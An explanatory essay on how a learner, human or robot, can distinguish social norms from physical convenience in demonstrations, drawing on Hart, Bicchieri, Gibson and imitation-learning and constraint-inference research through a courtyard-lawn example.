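# How a learner can tell norms from physical convenience in demonstrations

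## Required or merely easier: what has to be told apart

Learning from demonstration means learning how to behave by watching others. Children do it all the time, and engineers train robots in much the same way, from recordings of people's actions. A demonstration records what people did and in which situations, but not why. People do some things because they are quick, safe or comfortable in a given place, and other things to meet a requirement that the people nearby uphold. A learner, human or machine, that confuses the two may go on behaving acceptably for a long time, until the circumstances change.

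Suppose a courtyard has a rectangular lawn, 30 metres by 40, between two doors at opposite corners. A paved path follows the lawn's edges, so walking around it from door to door is 30 + 40 = 70 metres, while walking straight across the grass is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. A learner watches the courtyard for some weeks, and everyone it observes takes the path. On distance alone, each person walks 20 metres more than they need to, which takes about 14 seconds at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second. This extra distance or time, compared with the most efficient way of reaching the same goal, is the route's excess cost.

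People might keep to the pavement for any of three reasons. First, the pavement may be easier for reasons the learner already knows about, even though it is longer. If the ground is soft or the walker is pushing a pram, a metre of grass may take as much effort as a metre and a half of paving, so the 50-metre diagonal would count as 75 metres. (The two routes take equal effort when a metre of grass counts as 1.4 metres of paving.) Second, the grass may have a drawback that the walkers know about but the learner's model omits, such as low thorns that can't be seen from where the learner stands. Third, the lawn may be firm and harmless, and people would gladly save 14 seconds by crossing it, but a norm forbids it.

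A full inquiry would consider at least two more explanations. People may walk around the lawn out of habit, because builders fenced it off last year and nobody has thought about the route since. Or each person may happen to prefer the path because it runs past the roses. Either could look much like a norm, but the courtyard example omits them to keep the focus on the others.

In Woolf's *A Room of One's Own* (1929), the narrator walks across a college lawn, and a Beadle, a college officer, hurries to intercept her. Only Fellows and Scholars may walk on the grass, so she must use the gravel path. She remarks that "turf is better walking than gravel", so the norm requires her to take the less convenient route. Because the norm exempts Fellows, a learner that didn't know who they were would take the sight of one crossing the grass as evidence that no norm existed.

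### What makes a regularity a norm

In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights differs from its rule that men bare their heads in church. In both cases most people do the same thing most of the time, which is enough for a habit. Where there is a rule, people also treat a departure from it as a fault and press anyone who departs from it, or seems about to, to conform. They regard the departure as a good reason for criticism, and all but a hardened minority of those they criticise agree. These reactions reflect what Hart called the internal aspect of rules, meaning that at least some members see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. Chess players, for example, move the queen in the same way and also have views about how anyone ought to move it.

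Hart stressed that this attitude is not a feeling, and that people can accept a rule without any sense of compulsion. They show the attitude when they criticize others, make demands, or admit that a rebuke was fair. A learner can in principle observe all of these, but may watch people walk round a lawn for weeks without seeing any of them, because people have no reason to object unless someone walks across it.

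Criticism is not quite sufficient to show that there is a rule either. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, discusses an objection that goes back to the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock. Pedestrians step back from the kerb when a lorry passes, criticise those who don't, and think the criticism justified, yet they step back because it is sensible, not because a rule requires it. Similarly, someone in the courtyard may shout "Not over the grass!" because they know about the thorns. Adams suggests that responses to plain reasons vary finely with the circumstances, so that people step back further from a bigger or faster vehicle, whereas a rule tends to work in coarse categories, like a crossing signal that shows either "walk" or "don't walk". This difference is useful but hardly decisive, since some hazards are all-or-nothing and some rules have elaborate exceptions.

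In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of preferences and expectations. A behavioural rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it there provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation must include the possibility of a sanction, meaning a penalty or rebuke. Someone who stopped holding either belief would no longer want to follow the rule. Brushing one's teeth is nearly universal but isn't a social norm by this definition, because people would carry on even if their neighbours stopped.

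The definition separates the explanations of the walkers' behavior in the courtyard more sharply than Hart's does. A walker who keeps off the grass because of a norm may well cross once she believes that everyone crosses and nobody minds, while one who is avoiding thorns still won't want to step on them. But people also use one another as evidence about the ground. Someone who sees a dozen colleagues cross unharmed may conclude that the gardener has cleared the thorns, and follow them for entirely physical reasons.

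Bicchieri also separates the "ought" of prudence from the "ought" of obligation. Drivers ought to keep to the side of the road that others use because they risk their lives otherwise, while someone dividing a cake ought to cut equal parts because fairness obliges her to. Bicchieri's normative expectations concern only obligation. The distinction matters here because "you ought to go round" is also a natural thing to say about a lawn full of thorns, where the reason is prudence.

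Conventions are closely related to social norms. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of a crowded pavement, where it matters little which side people walk on so long as they agree. The paper says a key difference is that groups often back norms with actual or potential punishment, although it treats the two together for modelling. Bicchieri instead bases the distinction on conflict of interest. Her social norms govern situations in which each person has something to gain by not complying. The lawn can easily be such a case, since one person crossing saves 14 seconds and does no visible harm, but several hundred a day leave a strip of mud.

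In the courtyard, a norm is a requirement or prohibition that members of a group share, expect each other to follow, and may criticise each other for breaking. This definition is wider than Bicchieri's, which covers only informal norms, because a posted notice that people heed should count too. It still excludes rules that nobody follows. Adams points out that a law can be valid even if a whole society ignores it, as with a ban on jaywalking that nobody observes. A forgotten by-law about the grass would be legally relevant, but it would not explain why people walk round the grass.

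### What the surroundings offer

Physical convenience is an action's advantage over other available actions in time, effort or safety, given the surroundings and the person's body and ignoring any norms. The term for this availability is "affordance", which the psychologist James J. Gibson defines in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), as what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Walking is an affordance of firm, level ground, and falling off is an affordance of the brink of a cliff.

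Affordances depend on the body. People can sit on a surface at about knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult. A damp lawn may likewise be easy to cross for someone in boots but not for someone in a wheelchair. A learner therefore cannot tell from a plan of the courtyard which route is convenient. It has to work out how easily the people it watches can cross the grass, and a robot on small wheels would get this wrong if it considered only its own difficulties.

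Gibson also describes walking as steering into openings and away from surfaces that can injure, so we should expect people to keep well clear of the lawn if walking on it hurts. He allows that dangers can be hard to see. A nettle leaf can look harmless, and people often mistake poison ivy for ivy. The thorns in the lawn are also hard to see. People who use the courtyard every day have learned about them, but a newcomer sees only grass.

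On Gibson's account, an affordance does not come and go with the observer's needs. Prohibiting its use does not remove it either. The college turf was excellent for Woolf's narrator to walk on, which is why the college needed a Beadle to keep people off it. Still, the physical and the social are not fully separate. Gibson's own example is the postbox, which affords posting a letter only in a community with a postal system. Similarly, somebody laid the courtyard path, possibly to keep people off the grass. A learner can deal with this by taking the built surroundings as given, including the paving, and asking separately whether anyone disapproves when a person leaves the path.

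### More than one explanation can be true

The lawn can be both thorny and forbidden, and the two may be connected. A college might ban walking on ground that injures people, or a gardener might plant thorns to protect a ban that people had begun to ignore. Hart raises a related puzzle about obedience when he asks what difference it makes that a person would have done the same thing without the order. Many laws forbid things that most people would never think of doing. So a norm can exist, and members can sincerely accept it, without changing anyone's route.

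A learner therefore has at least two separate questions to answer, whether a norm forbids crossing the grass and whether the grass is harder to cross than it looks. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other. Finding thorns makes a norm less necessary to explain the detour, but a norm may still exist.

When a norm prohibits something, onlookers usually don't see anyone do it. Bicchieri holds that they can't tell whether a prohibition or something else explains the absence unless they assess people's beliefs and expectations. She seems right if the absence is all they have to go on. But beliefs and expectations have effects, some of which become visible when the grass dries out, a stranger crosses, or someone deliberately alters the courtyard.

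### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose no norm exists and people avoided the lawn only because it was sodden during the weeks of observation, but the learner concludes that crossing is forbidden. It will keep to the pavement in dry weather too, when nobody would mind if it crossed. The detour adds only 20 metres a trip, but a delivery robot that makes fifty trips a day would travel an extra kilometre. The error is also hard to correct, because a learner that never steps on the grass never finds out that nobody objects. If other newcomers copy it, they will take the detour as well.

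Suppose instead that a norm does exist, but the learner attributes the detour to wet ground. It behaves correctly as long as the ground stays wet. On the first dry day the diagonal becomes quicker, and the learner cuts across without recognising the mistake. The harm falls mostly on people who care about the lawn or about what keeping off it stands for, and it is hard to measure in metres. This mistake at least tends to be corrected, provided that somebody is watching and willing to speak up. How much weight each error deserves depends on the setting and on what the learner can undo afterwards.

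### Four tools

A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, often as a probability for each available action. The policy seen in the courtyard is to take the pavement when going from one door to the other. This is a complete description of the behaviour, but it doesn't include the reason for it.

A cost function assigns a number to each action or route according to how undesirable it is; a reward function does the same with the sign reversed. Measured in metres of easy walking, the pavement has a cost of 70 and the grass has a cost of 50*g* + *h* + *n*, where *g* is the known effort per metre of grass, *h* is any hidden cost, such as thorns, and *n* is the weight that walkers give to a norm against crossing the grass. If *g* is 1 and people reliably choose the route with the lower cost, their staying on the pavement shows that *h* + *n* is at least 20, but not how much of that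 sum comes from thorns and how much from the norm.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly influences. Here, the state of the ground and the norm each have an arrow to the choice of route. An intervention sets one factor from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If the caretaker enforces a ban only in wet weather, comparing wet days with dry ones can't separate the effect of the ban from that of the mud. Putting firm matting over the grass while the ban stays in force changes only the ground.

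Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should shift a belief. In its odds form, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If a learner starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a norm exists, then sees something three times as probable with the norm as without it, the odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however often it recurs.

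## Why copying demonstrations does not reveal the reason for them

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. In behavioural cloning, a program adjusts a policy until it does what the demonstrator did at each recorded moment, given what the demonstrator could observe. In the courtyard, a cloned policy would send a robot along the pavement from either door, as in every recording.

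Engineers usually check such a policy by holding out some of the demonstrations and measuring how well it predicts them. This check can mislead because a person also chose the actions in the held-out demonstrations, so whatever accompanied those actions in training still accompanies them. When the policy takes over, its own actions affect what it observes next, and it may reach situations that no demonstrator was in. This change is called distributional shift.

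### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings closely, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. Treating something that merely accompanies an expert's action as its cause is called causal confusion. One symptom is that the learner with more information performs worse.

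The causal graph shows why the mistake is easy to make. Some parts of the scene, such as a pedestrian ahead, have arrows to the driver's action, and others, such as the light, have none. But what happened a moment earlier has arrows to every part of the scene. This makes the previous moment a confounder, a common cause that makes things vary together even if they don't influence each other. Suppose a pedestrian stepped out and the driver braked, which turned on the light. A moment later, the light is on and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. Anyone who switched the light on and off by hand would find that the driver ignored it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, correctly predicting the expert's response to such interventions requires the right causal graph.

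"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested for causal confusion on two simulated control problems (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). Each task had two versions that used the same demonstrations and the same type of network, but in one the learner could also see the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The policies that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that could see it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

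De Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game GTA-V with and without a record of the car's recent positions. Adding this history lowered validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out data, from 0.989 to 0.834. But when driving, the policy with history covered a distance of 144.92, compared with 268.95 for the policy without it. It also averaged more collisions, 6.49 compared with 3.38, though the collision counts varied a lot. Choosing between the two policies by validation score would therefore have meant choosing the one that drove worse.

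### Repeating the last action

The next year, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, described a common form of the mistake, in which a policy learns to repeat the previous action. They named it the copycat problem. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light until it turns green, then accelerates. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the light changes, but a car that follows it never sets off. Wen and colleagues trained policies on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next. In all six, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. They also point out that all of de Haan and colleagues' experiments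 are copycat cases, because each adds the previous action to the input. Those experiments are therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of causal confusion.

People crossing the courtyard show the same regularity. Walking 70 metres takes about 50 seconds, so a camera that logs a walker's heading once a second records about 50 headings. A policy that repeats the previous heading predicts all of them correctly except the first and the one at the corner. The walker chooses the pavement over the diagonal at the first heading, so a policy can be 96 per cent accurate without learning anything about the lawn.

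In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) tested a small drone policy trained on about 5.5 million frames of simulated flight through forests. Its velocity errors on expert recordings were only 0.02 to 0.04 metres a second, yet it failed all 60 of its missions. Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Changing the last command shifted the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres a second, compared with 0.01 for the image or the goal. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead.

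Much larger robot policies still have related problems. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces their reliance on irrelevant features to training data made up of datasets that each have little variety and differ sharply from one another. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), models that should have packed a burger and then fries went straight to the fries. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes models that ignore the instruction and follow prominent objects or familiar layouts. Its remedy, which compares the model's processing with and without the instruction, raised success on real robots by 52.3 percentage points in unfamiliar conditions, so the policy it improved on must have failed more than half the time there.

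The evidence on whether more history hurts a learner is more mixed than it was in 2019. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit code and so needed to remember how many buttons it had pressed. When they added a training objective that made the network report this number, its reports on expert recordings became more accurate, but success on the task fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent. They conclude that the demonstrations covered too few of the histories that the robot would produce for itself. In *RoboTTT*, however, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) gave a large policy a much longer memory, and it averaged 79 per cent task completion on three assembly tasks, compared with 42 per cent for a policy that saw only the current moment.

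None of these robots was learning a norm, but learning norms from demonstrations presents the same difficulty with data. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), more data reduces shortcut learning only when it introduces the relevant variation, so another month of recordings from the same courtyard would probably add very little.

### Searching for the inputs that matter

De Haan and colleagues start their remedy by considering every set of inputs the expert might use. Each input either influences the action or doesn't, so 30 inputs give 2³⁰ possible causal graphs, over a billion, which is too many to train a separate policy for each. They instead train one network, switching off a random selection of inputs for each example and giving the network a list of which ones are off. After training, they can get the policy for any graph by giving the network the list of inputs that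 graph leaves out.

All these policies may fit the demonstrations, so the learner needs new evidence to choose between them. De Haan and colleagues collect it in one of two ways. In expert query mode, they run a mixture of the policies, find the situations where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. They then favour the graphs whose policies match the answers. In policy execution mode, they run a policy for a whole episode without consulting the expert and record its total reward. After each episode, they use linear regression to estimate how much each input contributes to a high reward, and the next graph they try is more likely to include the inputs that seem to help.

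On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution identified the true causes within tens of episodes. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed the images into 30 or 50 separate factors. On Pong and UpNDown, policy execution then did as well as a policy whose input never included the previous action. Expert queries worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this failure to the fact that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. Both methods need inputs that separate the factors cleanly. When MountainCar's inputs were scrambled together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

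### A norm that always comes with a kerb

Suppose the learner watches people in several courtyards. Some courtyards have a lawn with a kerb, a paved path around it and a sign that forbids crossing, and everyone there walks round the lawn. The others have only gravel, and everyone walks straight across. A policy that responds to the kerb, the path, the sign or any combination of them fits these demonstrations perfectly.

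A little algebra shows how wide the choice is. Let the policy give each courtyard a score of *a* × kerb + *b* × paving + *c* × prohibition, where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let a score of 1 mean "go round". The records require only that *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. All the weight could be on the kerb, all on the prohibition, or a third on each. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, prove the general version for linear policies. When inputs are redundant in this way, infinitely many sets of weights fit the demonstrations, and their predictions can diverge once the correlation breaks. The policies in the courtyards come apart only where a feature is missing:

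| Courtyard | Policy using the kerb | Policy using the paving | Policy using the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three present | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |
| No kerb | Crosses | Goes round | Goes round |
| No paving | Goes round | Crosses | Goes round |
| No prohibition | Goes round | Goes round | Crosses |

De Haan and colleagues' remedy could help here. For instance, the learner could ask someone what they would do at a lawn with a sign but no kerb. But the remedy has at least two limits when the aim is to find a norm. Both are inferences from how the method works, since their paper doesn't discuss norms.

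The method selects among observed inputs, and an unstated norm isn't one of them. If the courtyard has no sign, none of the billion graphs contains the prohibition on crossing the grass. At best, the method can find that people's routes depend on where the grass is. That is useful for imitation, but it is equally true whether people are avoiding thorns or following a norm. Asking the expert what to do doesn't distinguish the two, because "take the pavement" is the right answer in both cases. Visible traces of a norm, such as a caretaker at the window, could serve as inputs, but somebody would have to think of including them.

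The other limit affects policy execution, even where a sign makes the norm visible. Suppose the reward counts only the metres walked, and the learner tests its policies at a lawn that has a sign but no kerb. The policy that uses the kerb cuts across and has a return of −50, while the one that uses the prohibition goes round and has a return of −70. The method makes each graph's likelihood proportional to the exponential of its return, so it favours the kerb by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Changing the units would change the size of this factor, but the method would still favour the policy that breaks the norm, because its route is 20 metres shorter.

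A penalty of more than 20 metres for crossing would reverse the result, but the designer would have to know about the norm to include it. Inverse constraint learning instead tries to infer what demonstrators were avoiding from the rewarding behaviour they did not choose. Expert queries also avoid this error, since the expert would still say to go round. Policy execution goes wrong here, even though it gave better final rewards in de Haan and colleagues' tests. The score in a game is a good guide to what the expert wanted, but distance doesn't capture what people in a courtyard want if they also care about keeping off the grass.

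### Finding out what the demonstrator attends to

Later methods search for the relevant inputs with less trial and error. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither expert queries nor a reward. Each demonstration starts from a randomly chosen state, which removes the shared history that would otherwise make almost everything correlated. The method then uses tests of statistical dependence to decide which observed features to hide from the learner. It hides a feature if no part of the starting state is related both to that feature and to the expert's next few actions. Under the paper's assumptions, and with enough demonstrations, the method will not hide anything the expert uses.

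They tried the procedure on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. In both, a coloured mark in the corner of the image showed the previous action. The procedure clearly outperformed plain cloning and nearly matched painting out the mark by hand, though some gap remained for the arm. It works only if the misleading feature is visible and the learner can separate it from the rest of the image.

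The experimenter could start people from random positions in the courtyard. This would show that the lawn's location affects their routes, whatever their reason for avoiding it. But a sign that stood there in every trial would not vary, so the procedure would not reveal its effect even if everyone was obeying it. The guarantee doesn't cover the sign because it assumes that the expert responds only to the state that the experimenter randomises. To learn whether the sign mattered, the experimenter would have to vary it too, which means intervening on the rule.

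In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes and driving in a simulator for 71 minutes. During training, they penalised the network when its strongest activity was in parts of the image where the person wasn't looking. The finished policy needs no eye tracker. Averaged across the games, this improved scores over plain cloning by 13.0 per cent, and by 27.1 per cent when the screen also displayed the previous action. No method was best in every game. In the driving simulator, the improvement was 8.2 per cent on routes from the training data and 8.5 per cent on new ones.

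The method's theory assumes that irrelevant features don't affect where experts look, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. They also say the method isn't designed for the copycat problem, since gaze shows which part of a scene matters but doesn't stop a policy from repeating past actions. In the courtyard, gaze might hint at a person's reason. Someone worried about thorns may look at the ground, and someone worried about a rebuke may glance at the caretaker's window. But a person who has used the courtyard for years may look at neither, and a glance at the edge of the lawn would fit either reason.

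Dai and colleagues have the demonstrator point out what matters. The demonstrator sticks small markers on the relevant objects before a demonstration and describes the task aloud during it, with phrases such as "pick up the cup". The system blanks out the rest of the image and trains the robot on what remains. It then trains a second network to extract the same features from ordinary images, so that the robot can later work without markers or speech. This helps when, for example, a bowl always stood beside the cup during training but no longer does.

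In one user study, ten people taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and speech and five minutes to teach by demonstration alone. They gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and about eleven without. Robots trained on equal amounts of teaching time succeeded in more than 77 per cent of trials with markers and speech, compared with about 40 per cent without. The study was small, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, so newcomers might find it harder to know what to mark. Teachers can also forget a relevant object or mention an irrelevant one.

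Dai and colleagues describe this as conveying why the human acts, but the robot receives a list of the things the action depends on. They note that their system uses speech only to identify relevant objects, and that people's instructions often contain more. The system would draw the same box around the grass whether a teacher said "go round the grass, because walking on it isn't allowed" or said that the grass was full of thorns.

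## Predicting what people would do if there were no rule

A robot that has learned to go round the grass may still be unable to tell whether people are following a norm or just taking the easiest route. To find out, it needs a no-rule baseline, which is a prediction of what people would do if no norm existed, given their goals and the known physical inconvenience of each option. The learner works out this baseline separately from what people did, then compares the two.

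The learner infers where a person is going, lists the possible routes, judges each by physical effort alone, and compares the easiest, which is the baseline, with the one the person took. Someone who enters the courtyard by one door and leaves by the other presumably wanted to reach the second door. When the grass is dry and firm, the baseline is the 50-metre diagonal across it, and a person who keeps to the pavement walks 20 metres further than necessary. After a week of rain, the diagonal takes as much effort as 75 metres of paving, so the 70-metre pavement route becomes the baseline, and walking on it takes no extra effort that a norm would need to explain.

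This comparison is reliable only if the learner has correctly identified the person's goal and the drawbacks of each route. If a woman walks past the roses because she came to see them, a learner that thinks she only wants to reach the far door will wrongly conclude that she took a detour. The learner would make the same mistake if it overlooked thorns that she was avoiding on the shorter route. For now, we assume that the learner has both the goals and the drawbacks right.

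### Comparing plans

A newcomer can learn norms by watching whom people punish, but punishment is rare in a group whose members mostly comply. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, therefore propose learning from compliance. Their newcomer is a software agent with a library of plans that breaks each task into smaller ones, down to single actions. For example, travelling might mean flying, and flying might mean buying a ticket, getting to the airport and boarding. A plan recogniser infers someone's plan and goal from their actions. A planner then generates every other plan in the library that starts from the same situation and reaches the same goal.

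The algorithm keeps one list of candidate obligations and another of candidate prohibitions. Each candidate applies within a particular task, as in a rule against passing through London when travelling. At the start, the first list contains every possible obligation and the second is empty. Each observed run then changes the lists in three ways:

- An obligation that applied to the task stays on the list only if the person did what it requires.
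- Whatever the person did comes off the list of prohibitions for good, because the basic version assumes that nobody breaks norms.
- Whatever appears in an alternative plan but not in the observed one becomes a candidate prohibition, unless somebody has already been seen doing it.

Suppose the pavement runs round both sides of the lawn, and the first walker takes the east side and stops at a noticeboard. The candidate obligations include using the pavement, taking the east side and reading the noticeboard. The alternatives were to take the west side or cross the grass, so both become candidate prohibitions. The second walker takes the west side and ignores the noticeboard. This rules out the obligations to take the east side and to read the noticeboard, as well as the prohibition on the west side. The obligation to use the pavement and the prohibition on crossing the grass remain candidates,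 and seeing more people walk round the lawn will not rule out either.

A single person crossing the grass would remove both permanently. To allow for occasional violations, Oren and Meneguzzi replace the lists with two counters for each candidate. For a prohibition, one counts the times a person avoided the act when an alternative plan included it, and the other counts the times somebody did it. The algorithm keeps the prohibition if the ratio of the first to the second exceeds the designer's threshold. If 95 of 100 walkers use the pavement and 5 cross the grass, the ratio is 19 to 1, which would pass a threshold of 10.

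Neither version accounts for how inconvenient the alternatives are. Both would infer the same prohibition from a hundred people going round a swamp as from a hundred people going round a firm, dry lawn. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that physical inconveniences are common knowledge. In their example, every driver knows that a certain road is full of potholes, but a newcomer may not know that the police strictly enforce the speed limit on another. A learner could use this knowledge to discount plans that nobody would want to follow anyway, but the algorithms don't. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in convenience will produce false positives, and that a candidate obligation may simply be what suits people best, but they leave both problems to future work.

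Another kind of false positive is less troublesome. If a sundial stands in the middle of the lawn, nobody who keeps off the grass can visit it, so the algorithm will classify visiting the sundial as forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi point out that such mistakes don't matter in practice, since an agent that obeys the real norm can't reach the sundial anyway.

The evidence that the method works is thin. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, in which a simpler version identified the norms when every driver complied, but returned many false obligations when it had only a few runs. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes a method that also learns norms without sanctions, but keeps a probability for each possible rule. It reports that this method needs orders of magnitude less data than methods that rely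 mainly on trial and error.

### Cheaper routes that nobody takes

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses inverse constraint learning. It assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator can move, where each trip starts and ends, and what quantity the demonstrator was minimising. If the demonstrator took the permissible route with the lowest value of that quantity, then every route with a lower value that respects the known limits must break an unknown one. The paper calls these routes unsafe, although the limit they break could be a law as easily as a hazard.

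In the courtyard on a dry day, the 50-metre diagonal takes less effort than the pavement and nobody takes it, so something along it must be off limits. The whole lawn might be forbidden, or only a flower bed in the middle. Chou and colleagues narrow down the forbidden area by changing a small part of a demonstration and keeping the rest the same. For example, a walker could leave the pavement 3 metres before the corner and rejoin it 4 metres after, replacing 7 metres of paving with 5 metres of grass. If people are minimising distance and nobody takes this 68-metre route either, the triangle of grass at the corner must be off limits too.

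The method divides the space into cells and looks for sets of forbidden cells such that no demonstrated route passes through a forbidden cell and every easier route for the same trip passes through at least one. In a test on a 25-cell grid, there were 2²⁵ possible sets, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and adding the easier routes that the demonstrator hadn't taken reduced them to 3. No further demonstration could have distinguished between those three, because no trip on the grid had an easier route that passed through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

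Chou and colleagues also prove that the learner can be certain only about forbidden states within one step of the boundary. Even with ideal data, it could be sure that the edge of the lawn is forbidden, but to conclude anything about the middle it would need a further assumption, such as that forbidden areas usually have no gaps.

People are not perfect minimisers either. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly forbidden only if the quantity being minimised was less than 90 per cent of its value on the demonstrated route. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability that the route was forbidden fell steadily from 1 to 0. In the courtyard, the cut-off would be 63 metres. The diagonal would still be certainly forbidden on a dry day, but the 68-metre route across the corner would have only a 29 per cent probability of being forbidden,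 since people may not bother to save 2 metres. The driving experiment had the largest errors of any in the paper, as expected when some routes are mislabelled.

The method can also infer constraints that aren't tied to a particular place. In another test, a simulated robot had to cross hilly ground without slipping, and the method inferred the steepest permitted slope exactly from a single demonstration. This is encouraging for norms, because a learner that identified grass as the thing to avoid could apply that rule in another courtyard, where a map of the first courtyard's forbidden cells would be useless.

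These predictions depend on knowing the cost function. As *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. For example, people would take the same routes whether they were forbidden to cross a lawn or loved walking along the path. Methods therefore generally take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior the reward does not.

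### Which prohibition explains the most

When several prohibitions fit the demonstrations, the learner needs a way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable each would make the observed behaviour. They use a rule that dates from 2008 and that recent work such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses. The probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions, such as one walk through the courtyard) is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

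P(*ξ*) = exp(R(*ξ*)) / Z

Here *ξ* is the trajectory, R(*ξ*) is its total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available trajectories. People are therefore more likely to choose a trajectory with a higher reward, but they sometimes choose one with a lower reward.

A constraint C removes some trajectories and leaves the rewards of the others unchanged. For a demonstration that respects C, the top of the fraction stays the same, but the bottom shrinks to a smaller sum, Z(C). If the learner has N independent demonstrations and none of them breaks C, their joint probability is

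P(demonstrations given C) = [exp(R(*ξ*₁)) × … × exp(R(*ξ*ₙ))] / Z(C)ᴺ

Suppose the removed trajectories had a total probability of *p* without the constraint. Then Z(C) is (1 − *p*) × Z, so the constraint makes each demonstration 1/(1 − *p*) times as probable. If the baseline predicts that people would cross the grass nine times out of ten, forbidding it makes each walk on the pavement ten times as probable. If people would cross only one time in ten, the factor is 1.11. The best single explanation is therefore the constraint that rules out the behaviour with the highest baseline probability among those nobody demonstrated.

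Taken literally, this would lead the learner to forbid everything it had not seen, because each extra prohibition makes the demonstrations at least a little more probable. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, each on a single state, action or feature. They add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set amount. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off as a penalty on the number of constraints.

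In a simulated world of 81 squares, with 100 demonstrations, the procedure recovered most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, so they had almost no reason to make that move even without the ban. This is Hart's case of a law against something most people would never think of doing, and people's routes can't reveal a ban that doesn't change them.

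Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked to a fixed point on the other side of an obstacle. They estimated the reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle, rather than assuming that people minimise distance. A learner could get a baseline for the courtyard in the same way, by watching people at a similar lawn where it has good reason to think that anyone may cross. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor, though it also added three constraints that didn't exist. Because the obstacle was physical, the experiment shows that the method can detect avoidance in people's movements, but not that it can detect a norm.

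The method also requires that no demonstration break the constraint. If one person cuts across the lawn, the method rules out a ban on walking on the grass, however many others go round. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic version has the same weakness.

### Generating the alternatives

Listing everything a robot with a dozen joints could have done is much harder than listing the routes across a courtyard. Some methods find out by letting the robot experiment, so it may break the constraint it is trying to learn. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that avoids this problem, called Counterfactual KKT, which learns the constraint only from demonstrations that respected it.

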